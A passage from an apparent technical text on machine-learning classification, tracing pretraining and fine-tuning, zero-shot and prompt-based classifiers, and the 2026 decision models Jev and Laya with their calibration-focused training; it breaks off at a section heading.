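Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, trained text classifiers in three stages. They first pretrained a long short-term memory network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, which needs no labelling because the text itself contains the right answers. They then continued this training on text from the new task, such as film reviews, still without labels. In the last stage, called *fine-tuning*, they added a *classification head*, one or two small layers that turn the network's features into one score per class, and trained the combined network on labelled examples.

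A new head starts with random weights, so its early corrections can be large and can ruin what the layers below it learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder therefore trained only the last layer at first and began training one more layer with each pass over the data. They also set each layer's learning rate to that of the layer above divided by 2.6. The table shows error rates on held-out data from three tasks.

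| Training method | Film reviews, 2 classes | Questions, 6 classes | News, 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.9% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Pretrained, only the last layer adjusted | 6.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| Pretrained, all layers adjusted at once | 6.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Pretrained, with the full method | 5.0% | 5.7% | 5.4% |

With only 100 labelled film reviews, the method matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. The second comparison is realistic for a bank, which usually has plenty of unlabelled messages.

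Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a *transformer*, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced the year before. A recurrent network passes information along one word at a time. Each layer of a transformer instead recalculates every word's vector as a weighted average over all the words in the text:

$$\text{new vector}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

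Here v_j is a vector computed from word j, and s_ij is a score, computed with learned weights, for how much word j matters to word i. In "I don't want a refund", suppose that when word i is "refund", the scores are 0 for "I", 2 for "don't", 1 for "want", 0 for "a" and 1 for "refund". Softmax then gives "don't" about half the total weight, so the vector for "refund" is very different from the one in "I want a refund". The distance between "don't" and "refund" doesn't weaken the effect.

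Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT by hiding 15% of the words in a 3.3-billion-word collection of books and Wikipedia text and training it to predict them from the words on both sides. To use BERT as a classifier, a developer puts a special marker in front of the text. In the smaller version of BERT, the last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for the marker, and the classification head applies a softmax to weighted sums of these numbers. The bank's 77 classes require 77 × 768, or about 59,000, new weights on top of the 110 million pretrained ones. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights together. It took three passes over the labelled data and at most an hour on one of Google's machine-learning processors.

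The larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, averaged 82.1 points on a set of eight language tasks, up from 74.0 for the best systems before whole-network pretraining. The gain was small where labels were plentiful. Accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.9% on film review sentiment, which had 67,000 labelled examples, and from 61.7% to 70.1% on a task with 2,500.

### Eight labels per class

Ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable with only a handful of labels. In *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022) proposed SetFit, which gets more training material from the same labels by pairing the labelled messages, so that sixteen messages make 120 different pairs. It starts from a *sentence transformer*, a network already trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Fine-tuning then moves the vectors of two messages closer together if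 they have the same label and further apart if they don't. The classification head is a logistic regression on the resulting vectors.

| Labels per class | Ordinary fine-tuning, 355 million weights | SetFit, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43.0 | 62.3 |
| 64 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| All available | 84.8 | – |

These are averages over five datasets, and the scores varied widely between them. On customer reviews, classed as positive or negative, SetFit scored 88.5 with eight labels per class, close to the 92.4 of ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels. On text sorted into six emotions, it scored 48.8, compared with 92.6 for fine-tuning on all the labels. A few labels are enough when the pretrained vectors already nearly separate the classes, and the emotions evidently needed many more.

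### Tables without fitting

Pretraining on text from one source helps a model with text from another, but the columns of Fisher's iris table have nothing in common with those of a lender's records. TabPFN, a transformer for tables, is instead pretrained on the general task of learning from a table. Its best-known version appeared in *Nature* in 2025 in the paper *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*.

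*TLRD* (2026) describes how TabPFN is pretrained on many artificial classification problems. In each one, the network is trained to predict the labels of some rows from other rows that are already labelled. After pretraining, its weights stay fixed. A user supplies a table of labelled rows along with new rows, and the network returns class probabilities for the new ones. Like a nearest neighbour classifier, TabPFN keeps the labelled examples and compares new cases with them, but it learns how to compare them during pretraining, whereas a person has to choose the distance measure for a nearest neighbour classifier.

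The first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features, and the *Nature* version 10,000 rows and 500 features. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, gives limits of a million rows and 6,000 features for the version released in September 2026.

For decades, the usual choice for such tables was boosted trees, in programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost. Pretrained models have now overtaken them on standard tests. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first, and the top ten are all either pretrained models with default settings or systems that tune and combine many models automatically. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared the previous version, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost on 14 datasets of loan defaults. On 13 of them, TabPFN-3 was better at ranking borrowers who defaulted above those who didn't.

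The lead is smaller when new cases differ from the old ones. Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3.5 on predicting later rows from earlier ones, and on rows from groups, such as a hospital or country, that were missing from the training data. Carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still did best on these tests and on very large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on tables of at most 100,000 rows. Hand's bank faced this harder kind of problem, because it had to judge new applicants by the records of old ones.

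TabPFN needs no fitting, but it still needs labelled rows. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tried to avoid labels by giving table rows to general language models. On 32 datasets, the mid-sized and larger models did about as well with no labelled examples as a version of TabPFN-3 did with 16. Eight of the datasets came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. A language model can do this because columns and classes have names, such as "missed payments" and "default", that appear in its training text.

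### Classes without examples

The fine-tuned classifiers above identify a class by its position in a list. "Refund request" might be class 23, and the calculation doesn't use its name. In 2008, two groups of researchers proposed changing this.

Ming-Wei Chang and three colleagues called their method *dataless classification*, which Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) describe in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*. The program represents each text by how strongly its words are associated with each Wikipedia article, and represents each class name the same way. It then picks the class whose representation is most similar to the text's. A message about a double charge and the label "refund request" might both be strongly associated with articles on payments and consumer rights, even if they share no words.

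Hugo Larochelle, Dumitru Erhan and Yoshua Bengio used the term *zero-data learning* for a slightly different task. Their classifier trained on labelled examples and descriptions of some classes, then had to recognise other classes from their descriptions alone. They tested it on printed characters and on molecules for drug discovery.

A bank with labels for 50 of its 77 classes could use zero-data learning to add the other 27, but a bank with no labels needs something like dataless classification, which Yin and colleagues thought research on *zero-shot classification* should aim for. The dataless method put 28.6% of questions from Yahoo's question-and-answer site into the correct one of ten topics, compared with 10% for guessing.

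### Classes as sentences

Yin and colleagues treated classification as a question of *entailment*, or whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned BERT on large existing collections of sentence pairs that people had marked as entailing or not, then used it for tasks outside its training data.

To classify the bank's messages this way, a developer writes a sentence, called a hypothesis, for each class. The model then scores whether the message implies it. The probabilities here are invented:

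| Hypothesis | "I was charged twice, I need a refund" | "You charged me correctly, I don't want a refund" |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is asking for a refund. | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| The customer has lost a card. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The customer is asking about an exchange rate. | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two-word refund model gave both messages 0.62. An entailment model can tell them apart because in many of its training pairs a negation reverses the answer. The developer can add a class by writing another sentence.

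The early results were modest. With no labelled topics, a combination of three entailment models classified 45.7% of the Yahoo questions correctly. Another model, trained to match 100,000 Wikipedia articles with their categories, did better on topics, with 52.1%, but worse on emotions and on reports of disasters, which have little to do with Wikipedia's categories.

Entailment training also helped when some classes had labels. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on five of the ten topics, with 130,000 labelled questions each. It scored 72.6% on those topics and 44.3% on the other five. Training the model on entailment beforehand lowered the first score to 70.9% and raised the second to 52.1%.

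The wording of the hypothesis strongly affected accuracy. When Yin and colleagues replaced the class name with its dictionary definition, the combined model's accuracy on topics fell from 48.4% to 26.0%. "Sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition", which is accurate, but people don't write that way in questions. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, found that the accuracy of such models varied widely between datasets. The method is also slow when there are many classes, because the model must process the message once for every hypothesis. The bank would need 77 runs for each message.

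### Matching images with captions

OpenAI's CLIP brought classes named in words to images. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. In each pretraining step, CLIP learns to match 32,768 images with their captions. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image's vector.

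*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, points out that CLIP's prediction step is a logistic regression. The image's vector supplies the features. The weights are the caption's vector, which CLIP calculates from the text, whereas Fisher calculated his weights from measurements of flowers. If an image has the vector (0.8, 0.6), "a photo of a dog" has (0.6, 0.8) and "a photo of a cat" has (1, 0), the scores are 0.96 for the dog and 0.80 for the cat. Softmax with a temperature of 0.1 turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.17.

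*CHiLS* (2023) reports that CLIP does much better with "A photo of a dog." than with "dog" alone, because it was trained on captions rather than single words.

### Prompts and next-token probabilities

A large language model needs no special training to work as a classifier. It predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and applying softmax. A developer can write a prompt that contains the customer's message and the question "Is the customer asking for a refund?" and compare the scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

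Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.42 and "No" a probability of 0.18. The other 0.40 belongs to tokens such as "The" or "It", which could begin a longer reply. The developer ignores those and rescales the rest:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$$

The result is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels out, so p depends only on the difference between the two scores z. The software can apply a decision threshold to p as it would with any other classifier, and the model doesn't have to write anything. The probability may need calibrating first, particularly if the model has been further trained as an assistant.

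Class names of several tokens complicate the calculation. If "exchange" has a probability of 0.2 and "rate" has a probability of 0.9 after "exchange", then "exchange rate" gets 0.18. Longer names tend to get lower probabilities simply because more factors are multiplied. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, mostly compared likelihoods per token to correct for this. It also used meaningful names such as "True" and "False" in place of 0 and 1. A simpler solution is to list the classes in the prompt as options A, B and C, so that every answer is a single token.

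Salesforce's small language model HyperClassifier chooses actions for the company's customer-service agents. In *Solving Real-Time AI Classification for Agentforce*, Pentyala and Zhu explain that it represents each class by its own special token and reuses its stored calculations for the instructions with every message. They report that it is 30 times faster than general-purpose models. They had no labels from people, so they measured its accuracy against the consensus of several stronger models. Any mistake those models share would count as correct.

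GPT-3's prompts could also include labelled examples, typically between 10 and 100. These examples don't change the model's 175 billion weights. The model uses them only when it processes the request, as TabPFN does. Developers later fine-tuned language models on labelled data from many other people's tasks, phrased as instructions, so that the models would follow new instructions without examples. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) names Google's FLAN and OpenAI's InstructGPT as early models of this kind.

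### Biases from wording and order

A language model can give the name of the right class a low probability because different words for the same thing split the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this effect. Suppose a prompt ends "This message is about a", and the classes are "refund" and "complaint". The model might give "complaint" 0.30, "refund" 0.25 and "reimbursement" 0.20. The two words for getting money back total 0.45, but the classifier compares only the class names, so it picks "complaint".

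Their correction divides each probability by the one that the same word gets when the prompt leaves out the message:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{message, prompt})}{P(y \mid \text{prompt})}$$

If "complaint" has a probability of 0.15 without the message and "refund" has 0.05, the scores are 0.30/0.15 = 2 for "complaint" and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for "refund", so the classifier chooses "refund". *Yuan 1.0* (2021), which describes a Chinese language model with 245 billion weights, uses a similar correction and gives each class five synonyms.

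*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change the answer if the total probability of all the other words is smaller than the gap between the top two classes. In the example, the other words have 0.45 and the gap is 0.05, so the competition can change the answer. If the developer lists the classes in the prompt and the other words drop to 0.02, it no longer can.

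*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the examples in its prompt or came near the end of the prompt. If a bank gave it nine examples of lost cards and one of a refund, it would therefore label too many messages as lost cards. GPT-3 also favoured words that were common in its pretraining text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

Lettered options solve the problem of synonyms, but Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that models prefer certain letters, such as A, whatever the options say. If the refund class gets 0.80 as option A and 0.60 as option B, the developer can average the two and use 0.70. Each order takes one run of the model, so putting each of 77 classes in each position once takes 77 runs, as many as the entailment method.

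### Small models that take class names as input

Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2025), in *GLiClass*, adapted GLiNER, an earlier model for finding names in text, to score many classes in a single run. The input is a list of class names, each with a marker in front, followed by the message. A transformer processes all of it together and produces one vector for the message and one for each class. The score for each class is the dot product of its vector and the message vector. Since the class names are in the same input, the model can also compare them with one another, which an entailment model can't do.

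The largest GLiClass model has 439 million weights, and Stepanov and colleagues trained it first on 1.2 million examples from many tasks. Its average F1 on 13 datasets was 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the best entailment-style model in the same tests. The difference in speed is much greater with many classes. When the number of classes rose from 1 to 128, the GLiClass model slowed by about 8%, from 19 texts per second to 18, while one of the entailment-style models went from 25 texts per second to one every two seconds.

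Long lists of classes still cause problems. Stepanov and colleagues noticed that as the list grew, the connection between each marker and its class name weakened, and a very short message could get lost among the names. They added training data with varied numbers of classes to reduce the problem.

Other designs separate the classes from the text. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) uses one network for the text and another for the labels, so a user can calculate the vectors of a huge number of labels in advance. *SCX Router* (2026) points out that this design can't compare individual words of the label with words of the text. Its own model, which chooses the language model to handle a request, runs the text through a language model first and adds the class names at the end, so the stored calculations for the text can be reused when the classes change.

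### Classes defined by a written policy

A name like "refund request" doesn't fully define a class. For example, the bank may want to exclude customers who ask how long a refund takes. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that classify a text according to a written policy. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, which anyone can download. The policy is part of the request, so a bank or a social media company can change the rules without retraining the model. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a person check how they applied the policy but makes them much slower than GLiClass. OpenAI said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

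*Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) gives similar information to a small language model. A retrieval step first narrows the classes to a few candidates. The model then receives the message, the candidates' names and definitions, and rules for telling apart easily confused classes. The system creates these rules from the class names and a description of the task, without labelled examples. Definitions had made Yin's entailment models perform worse in 2019, but those models could only check whether a text implied a sentence, while later models can apply a definition as an instruction.

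### Zero-shot models against fine-tuned ones

Aarab, a researcher at the European Central Bank, compared 38 models on 22 English datasets without using any labelled examples from those tasks. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the classes, for the best model of each type and, for comparison, for BERT without any further training.

| Type of model | Weights | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets |
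|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker (Qwen3-Reranker-8B) | 8 billion | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Instruction-tuned language model (Mistral-Nemo) | 12 billion | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model (GTE-large) | a few hundred million | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3-large) | a few hundred million | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| BERT with no further training | 340 million | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

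Rerankers sort search results by relevance, so Aarab used the text as the query and the class descriptions as the results. Embedding models compare the vector of the text with the vector of each class description, much like CLIP, and they offered the best compromise between accuracy and speed. Aarab left out language models with more than 12 billion weights because he was interested in fast, cheap classifiers, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models could do. He also couldn't rule out that some models had been pretrained on the datasets, which are public.

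On the bank's own kind of data, a few labels still made a large difference in 2025. The table combines the results for the largest GLiClass model on BANKING77 with those that Casanueva and colleagues reported in 2020 for their task-specific classifier:

| Classifier | Labelled examples per class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLiClass | 0 | 0.56 |
| GLiClass | 8 | 0.86 |
| Casanueva and colleagues | 10 | 0.85 |
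| Casanueva and colleagues | all available | 0.93 |

The GLiClass scores are F1 and the others are accuracy, so small differences between the two mean little. The gap between zero and eight labels per class is far too large to be explained by the choice of metric. Eight labels for each of 77 classes still means labelling 616 messages. The smallest GLiClass model, with 33 million weights, rose from 0.03 to 0.66 with the same labels, so it depended on them far more.

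A larger model doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of fine-tuning. In 2022 Tunstall and colleagues compared SetFit with GPT-3 on eleven practical tasks with only 50 labelled examples each. A SetFit model with 355 million weights scored 71.3, GPT-3, which is about 500 times as large, scored 62.7, and people scored 73.5.

Language models have improved much since then, and on some classes they now need no labels. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared zero-shot language models with a fine-tuned ConfliBERT, a version of BERT for texts about political conflict, at sorting descriptions of attacks by type. On bombings, the most common type, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95 and ConfliBERT 0.96. On the class "Unknown", ConfliBERT had 0.65, while Gemini had 0.07, Claude Haiku 0.03 and DeepSeek V3 0.09.

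Words like "explosion" and "detonated" identify a bombing. "Unknown" is a class for reports that fit none of the others, and the people who labelled the data had their own habits about when to use it. ConfliBERT could learn those habits from the labelled reports, but the language models had no examples to learn from.

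## How the decision models of 2026 work

TypeSafe, a San Francisco company, released its model Jev in mid-September 2026. Like the GLiClass models, Jev reads the names of the classes along with the text, so a developer can ask it a new question without training anything. TypeSafe has published the format of Jev's requests and answers but very little about the model itself. Several open models copy the format, and their designs show at least one way to build such a system.

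### A support ticket

A request to Jev contains a *state* and a set of questions. The state is the material to judge, which may be an email or a structured record. TypeSafe's *Introduction*, the opening page of the company's documentation, lists three types of question:

| Type | What it asks | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `choice` | Which of these options fits? | the chosen option, a probability for every option, a confidence |
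| `score` | Where on this scale does the state belong? | a position on the scale, a probability for every level, a confidence |
| `noul` | Is this statement true? | a number between 0 and 1 |

Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, use the ticket "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." The support software has to find out which team should handle it, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. In the format that Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, sets out, the request could look like this:

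```json
{
  "model": "jev-latest",
  "state": {
    "message": "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today."
  },
  "questions": {
    "team": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Which team should handle `message`?",
      "criteria": {
        "billing": "Charges, invoices and refunds",
        "technical": "Bugs and outages",
        "account": "Login and personal details",
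        "other": "Anything else"
      }
    },
    "urgency": {
      "type": "score",
      "instructions": "How soon does the customer want an answer?",
      "criteria": ["No deadline", "Within a few days", "Today"]
    },
    "refund": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Is the customer asking for a refund?"
    }
  }
}
```

A shortened answer, with invented numbers, might be:

```json
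{
  "team": {
    "choice": "billing",
    "probabilities": {"billing": 0.93, "technical": 0.02, "account": 0.04, "other": 0.01}
  },
  "urgency": {
    "score": 1.78,
    "probabilities": {"0": 0.02, "1": 0.18, "2": 0.80}
  },
  "refund": {"noul": 0.97}
}
```

The urgency of 1.78 is the probability-weighted average of the levels, 0 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.18 + 2 × 0.80. A score of 1.0 might mean that Jev puts nearly all the probability on the middle level, or that it splits the probability evenly between the lowest and highest, so software should look at the probabilities as well.

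Ordinary code then acts on the probability. With the bank's costs from earlier, calling a clerk is worthwhile only if the probability of a refund request is between 0.056 and 0.5. Here it is 0.97, so the software opens a refund request without asking anyone. How well this works depends on how well Jev's probabilities are calibrated.

TypeSafe says Jev evaluates every question "in parallel and in isolation" against the same state, so it can't use its answer about the team when it judges urgency. A company that wants stricter deadlines for billing than for technical problems has to write that rule in its own code. TypeSafe recommends narrow questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds. For example, it advises against asking Jev to rate a startup's pitch, and suggests asking separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combining the scores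 with a formula. This formula will often be a weighted sum of Jev's answers, as in Fisher's method.

This arrangement doesn't ensure that the answers agree with one another. If a developer asks whether the customer wants a refund and also whether the customer does *not* want one, the two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.3. *JevBench* (2026), which tests decision models for coherence, also doesn't assume that questions are isolated, and treats the other questions in a request as part of each question.

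### What TypeSafe has kept to itself

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch announcement by the company's founder, Diogo Almeida, attributes Jev to a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). It explains what these are meant to achieve but not how they work. Maier (2026), in *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model*, notes that there is no technical report, paper or public copy of the weights. The training data is also secret, according to *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), which tested version 1.13.0 through TypeSafe's online service.

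Almeida compared three targets for reinforcement learning in a talk before the launch, according to AI Engineer's written account, *Jev CEO* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and training reinforces whatever earns a higher reward. The method behind chat assistants rewards replies that people prefer, and a newer method used for mathematics and code rewards answers that a program can verify. TypeSafe's target is calibrated decisions. Almeida said that this is not a form of the verifiable method, but he didn't confirm whether the reward comes during a task or only at the end, so we still know almost nothing about RLCD's procedure.

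In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) tries to infer Jev's design from its responses. He reports sending about 10,000 requests and observing, among other things, how the response time changed with the length of the state and what happened when the questions came in a different order. His best guess is a transformer that reads from left to right, like most language models. It would process the state once, let each question build on that result in a separate branch, and read the probabilities directly from the network's internal vectors. He thinks the network probably also activates only part of its weights for each token, though he is least certain of this, and he calls the whole reconstruction "quite speculative".

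Response times are weak evidence of whether Jev handles several questions in one *forward pass*, a single run of the input through the network. According to TypeSafe's documentation, extra questions barely slow Jev down. That would be true if the questions shared the work on the state, but also if TypeSafe's servers processed several copies of the state in parallel. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that the documentation doesn't settle whether the questions share a forward pass.

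Others have made different guesses. *Benchmarking System One Models for Time-Series Decision Making* (2026) illustrates one possible design with BERT, which reads in both directions. Zhang (2026), in *What Is RLCD?*, derives RLCD from the reward models used to train chat assistants. A reward model scores two replies, and a sigmoid of the difference gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. With more than two candidates, the sigmoid becomes a softmax. If the reward is calibrated and the candidates are the developer's options, the reward model becomes something like Jev. The resemblance is weak evidence, because any classifier with several classes can end in a softmax, though the idea is attractive because Almeida worked on the research behind ChatGPT. All of these accounts are educated guesses, as Raschka calls his own.

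### One mask token per option

Laya does the same job as Jev, and anyone can download its weights and use them under a free licence. Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, founder of the small company Convai Innovations, released it within days of Jev's launch. The fullest description is in *Laya* (2026), an article on the Korean forum for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch.

Laya is built on an *encoder*, a transformer in which each token can use information from the tokens on both sides of it. The English version starts from ModernBERT-large, a newer BERT-style model with 395 million pretrained weights, and adds a small decision head for a total of 421 million. The multilingual version has 322 million.

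For each question, the software writes one sequence of tokens:

1. the type of question and its instructions, such as "Which team should handle `message`?"
2. for every option, a mask token followed by the option's name and description, such as "billing: charges, invoices and refunds"
3. the state, here the customer's ticket

In BERT's pretraining, mask tokens replaced the hidden words. Laya puts a mask token before each option and uses it to collect evidence about that option. The encoder produces a vector for each mask token. This vector depends on the instructions, the ticket and all the options. The decision head, a two-layer transformer, turns each vector into a single score.

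Suppose that the four mask tokens for the team question get scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0 and −1. The software applies a softmax to them:

| Option | Score z | e to the power z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.71 |
| technical | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| account | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| other | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 10.41 | 1 (before rounding) |

Before the softmax, Laya divides the scores by a temperature that depends on the type of question and the number of options. The question about urgency gets its own sequence, with its own copy of the ticket and a softmax over three levels. Laya processes all the sequences as one batch, so it needs only one forward pass. No question can influence another because each has its own sequence.

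This design also lets a model accept options that were not in its training data. A classification head on BERT has separate weights for each class, so the bank would have to train new ones for a 78th class. Laya's head uses the same weights to turn the vector of any mask token into a score, and the input text describes the options, so the options can change without any change to the weights. If the company replaces its four teams with "cancel" and "keep", the software writes two mask tokens and two descriptions into the sequence, the encoder computes two vectors, and the softmax runs over two scores.

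A model that accepts new options may not judge them well. Convai Innovations admits that the standard version of Laya did about as well as random guessing on its own benchmark of typed decisions, and describes the model as "a fast base to specialise, not a zero-shot decision engine". It expects companies that want reliable answers to their own questions to fine-tune Laya on labelled examples, as they would have done with BERT in 2018.

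Long lists of options also run out of space. The English version reads at most 512 tokens, and the options of a `choice` question share a fixed part of that. Four options leave room for a proper description of each, but with the 77 classes of BANKING77, Maier explains, only three or four tokens remain for each one. If the software keeps only the first two words of each name, "card payment fee charged", "card payment not recognised" and "card payment wrong exchange rate" all become "card payment", and training cannot help the model tell them apart. Giving the options a larger share would leave less room for the customer's message. Jev takes up to 255 options and 32,000 tokens per request, so it either has much more space for the options or presents them differently.

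### Training with noise and a scoring rule

Convai Innovations also calls its training method RLCD, a name it borrowed from TypeSafe, but it wrote its own procedure, which may or may not resemble the original. The components are public: random noise on the scores, a proper scoring rule as the reward, and the REINFORCE update formula, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

Take the support ticket again, and suppose that the label in the training data is "billing". The model's own scores are 2.0, 0.5, 0 and −1. The training program makes several copies of this list and adds a little random noise to every score. Laya draws the noise from a bell curve centred on 0, so that a score is as likely to go up as down. It then computes the probabilities for each copy and grades them. With the logarithmic rule, the grade is the logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to "billing":

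| | billing | technical | account | other | Probability of "billing" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| Copy A | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.3 | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Copy B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.51 | −0.67 |

The average reward of the two copies is −0.44, which serves as the *baseline*. Copy A did 0.24 better than the baseline and copy B did 0.24 worse. REINFORCE moves the scores towards the noise that did better than average and away from the noise that did worse:

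$$\Delta z \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar R)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here ε_i is the noise added to copy i, R_i is its reward, R̄ is the baseline and n is the number of copies. For "billing", the noise was +0.5 in copy A and −0.6 in copy B, so the change is (0.24 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.6)/2, or about +0.13. The changes for the other three options are about −0.07, +0.01 and −0.06. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights of the head and the encoder to move the scores in these directions.

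The score for "account" rose slightly, although "account" is wrong. This happened by chance, because there were only two copies. Such errors cancel out over many copies and many tickets.

Because the scoring rule is proper, honest probabilities earn the best average reward. Besides the logarithmic rule, Laya uses the *spherical* rule, which divides the probability of the right answer by the length of the whole list of probabilities:

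$$\text{spherical reward} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

For the ticket this is 0.71/0.73, or about 0.97. The spherical reward lies between 0 and 1, so one confident mistake can't outweigh everything else, as it can under the logarithmic rule.

`score` questions need a rule that respects the order of the levels. If the right urgency is "today", answering "within a few days" is a smaller mistake than answering "no deadline". The *ranked probability score* adds up the probabilities level by level, here from "no deadline" to "today", and compares the running totals with those of the truth, which are 0, 0 and 1. A forecast certain of "within a few days" has totals of 0, 1 and 1, which differ in one place, so its loss is 1. A forecast certain of "no deadline" has totals of 1, 1 and 1, so its loss is 2. The logarithmic rule would give both an infinite loss.

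Laya's training favours calibration because of its scoring rule, not because it uses reinforcement learning. Ordinary classifier training with the logarithmic score has favoured calibration in the same way since the 1950s. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning* describes how companies train chat models: the model writes replies, a reward model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the grades. The grade depends on words the model has already chosen, and backpropagation can't differentiate through that choice, so the algorithm has to learn by trial and error. In Laya's training, the right answer is already known and the reward changes smoothly with the scores, so a computer can calculate the best direction exactly. For the logarithmic rule, that direction is the label minus the probability, y − p, as in logistic regression: +0.29, −0.16, −0.10 and −0.04. If the noise is small,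 REINFORCE gives nearly the same direction on average, with added randomness.

The reward alone did not make Laya calibrated. According to Maier, its calibration error was 0.466 at first and fell to 0.081 after Convai Innovations fitted a temperature for each type of question. A proper scoring rule pushes a model towards the true frequencies in its training data, but new questions can be very different from that data.

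### Calibration rewards for models that write

Researchers at MIT had already published a method with a similar name and a similar idea. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues on overconfidence, calls it RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes how it works. A language model reasons about a question and about its own uncertainty, then writes an answer and a confidence. RLCR adds a Brier term to the usual reward for a right answer:

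$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. The usual reward averages 0.60 whatever the stated confidence, so it does not penalize overconfidence. With the Brier term, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for a stated confidence of 1 and 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 for a stated confidence of 0.6.

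The researchers tested a model with seven billion weights on questions and mathematics problems, including six datasets it had not trained on. RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90% and did better than training a separate classifier afterwards to estimate confidence. When the model wrote several answers to a question, choosing the one with the highest stated confidence improved accuracy, so the stated confidence helped to identify the right answers.

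MIT's RLCR and Laya's training both reward probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Under RLCR, the model writes its confidence as text, after reasoning that may run to many tokens. Laya computes its probabilities directly from its scores, without reasoning first. RLCR needs reinforcement learning because its models generate text, which Laya doesn't do.

An Amazon paper, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, studies language models that reason in text and then give a decision as a single token, whose probability the software can read. Rewarding only correct decisions improved performance but made the models extremely overconfident. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled data gave much better calibration but smaller performance gains. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the decision token repeating a conclusion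 already reached in the reasoning. If the reasoning ends in "so this belongs to billing", the next token is almost certain to be "billing", even if the argument was weak. A reward that acts directly on the decision token's probability preserved accuracy and cut calibration error by up to nine percentage points. Decision models avoid this problem because they don't write out any reasoning, but they also lose any benefit it would have brought.

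### Decision models built from language models

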